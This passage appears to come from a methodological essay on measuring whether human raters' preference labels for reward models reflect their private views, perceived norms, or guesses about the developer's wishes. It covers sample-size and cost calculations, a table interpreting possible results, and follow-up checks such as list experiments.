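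To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}560$$

independent labels. Labels from the same rater are correlated, however. If each rater gives 20 labels and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of $1+19\times0.1=2.9$, to about 4,500. That is about 225 raters per group. Because of the correlation, it would be better to hire more raters than to ask each one for more labels.

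Thirteen groups would need about 58,500 labels from roughly 2,900 raters. At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, that comes to about $29,000 before bonuses. A developer with less money could begin with the thirteenth group and the three flat-paid, anonymous groups, which would cost about $9,000.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Raters asked for their own view choose the approved answer less often than raters asked about most people | Raters can separate the two, and a clearer question would recover more private judgments |
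| Raters asked for their own view choose the approved answer less often when anonymous | Named raters were adjusting their answers for the reviewer |
| A bonus for matching makes raters asked for their own view choose the approved answer more often | The bonus leads raters to report what they expect others to say |
| Ordinary labels match the answers about most people, pair by pair | Ordinary labels largely record the perceived norm |
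| Ordinary labels match the answers about the developer, pair by pair | Ordinary labels largely record a guess about the developer's wishes |
| All three questions produce the same labels | Private views coincide with the perceived norm and the presumed wish, or raters ignored the wording |

Researchers have to compare the groups pair by pair because averages can match by accident. Suppose the approved answer gets 40 percent of the labels from anonymous raters giving their own view, 65 percent from those asked about most people, 53 percent from those asked about the developer, and 53 percent from the ordinary group. The ordinary raters might be guessing at the developer's wishes, or they might be a roughly even mix of people reporting their own views and people reporting what they think most people prefer. These explanations predict different labels on pairs where raters think the developer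 and the public disagree.

The last row of the table is also ambiguous. Including a few pairs on which opinion is known to differ from the perceived norm would help resolve it, as would asking raters afterwards what question they had been asked. If they remember correctly and the labels still coincide, conformity has probably not distorted the data much, because raters would mostly have given the same answers anyway.

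If anonymity changes nothing, raters may already be candid, may not have believed the promise, or may be protecting their self-image. The experiment is also too small to detect shifts of two or three points reliably, so finding no difference would not rule them out. A developer could measure the wish to please more closely by also giving some groups opposite hints, as de Quidt and colleagues did.

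Answers from the anonymous raters who are paid a flat rate and asked for their own view would still only estimate private judgment. A developer could check that estimate by running a list experiment with a much larger group on two or three of the most contested questions. If both methods showed about 60 percent support for A while ordinary labels showed 45 percent, the developer would have good evidence that the usual procedure had trained the reward model to prefer the wrong answer.
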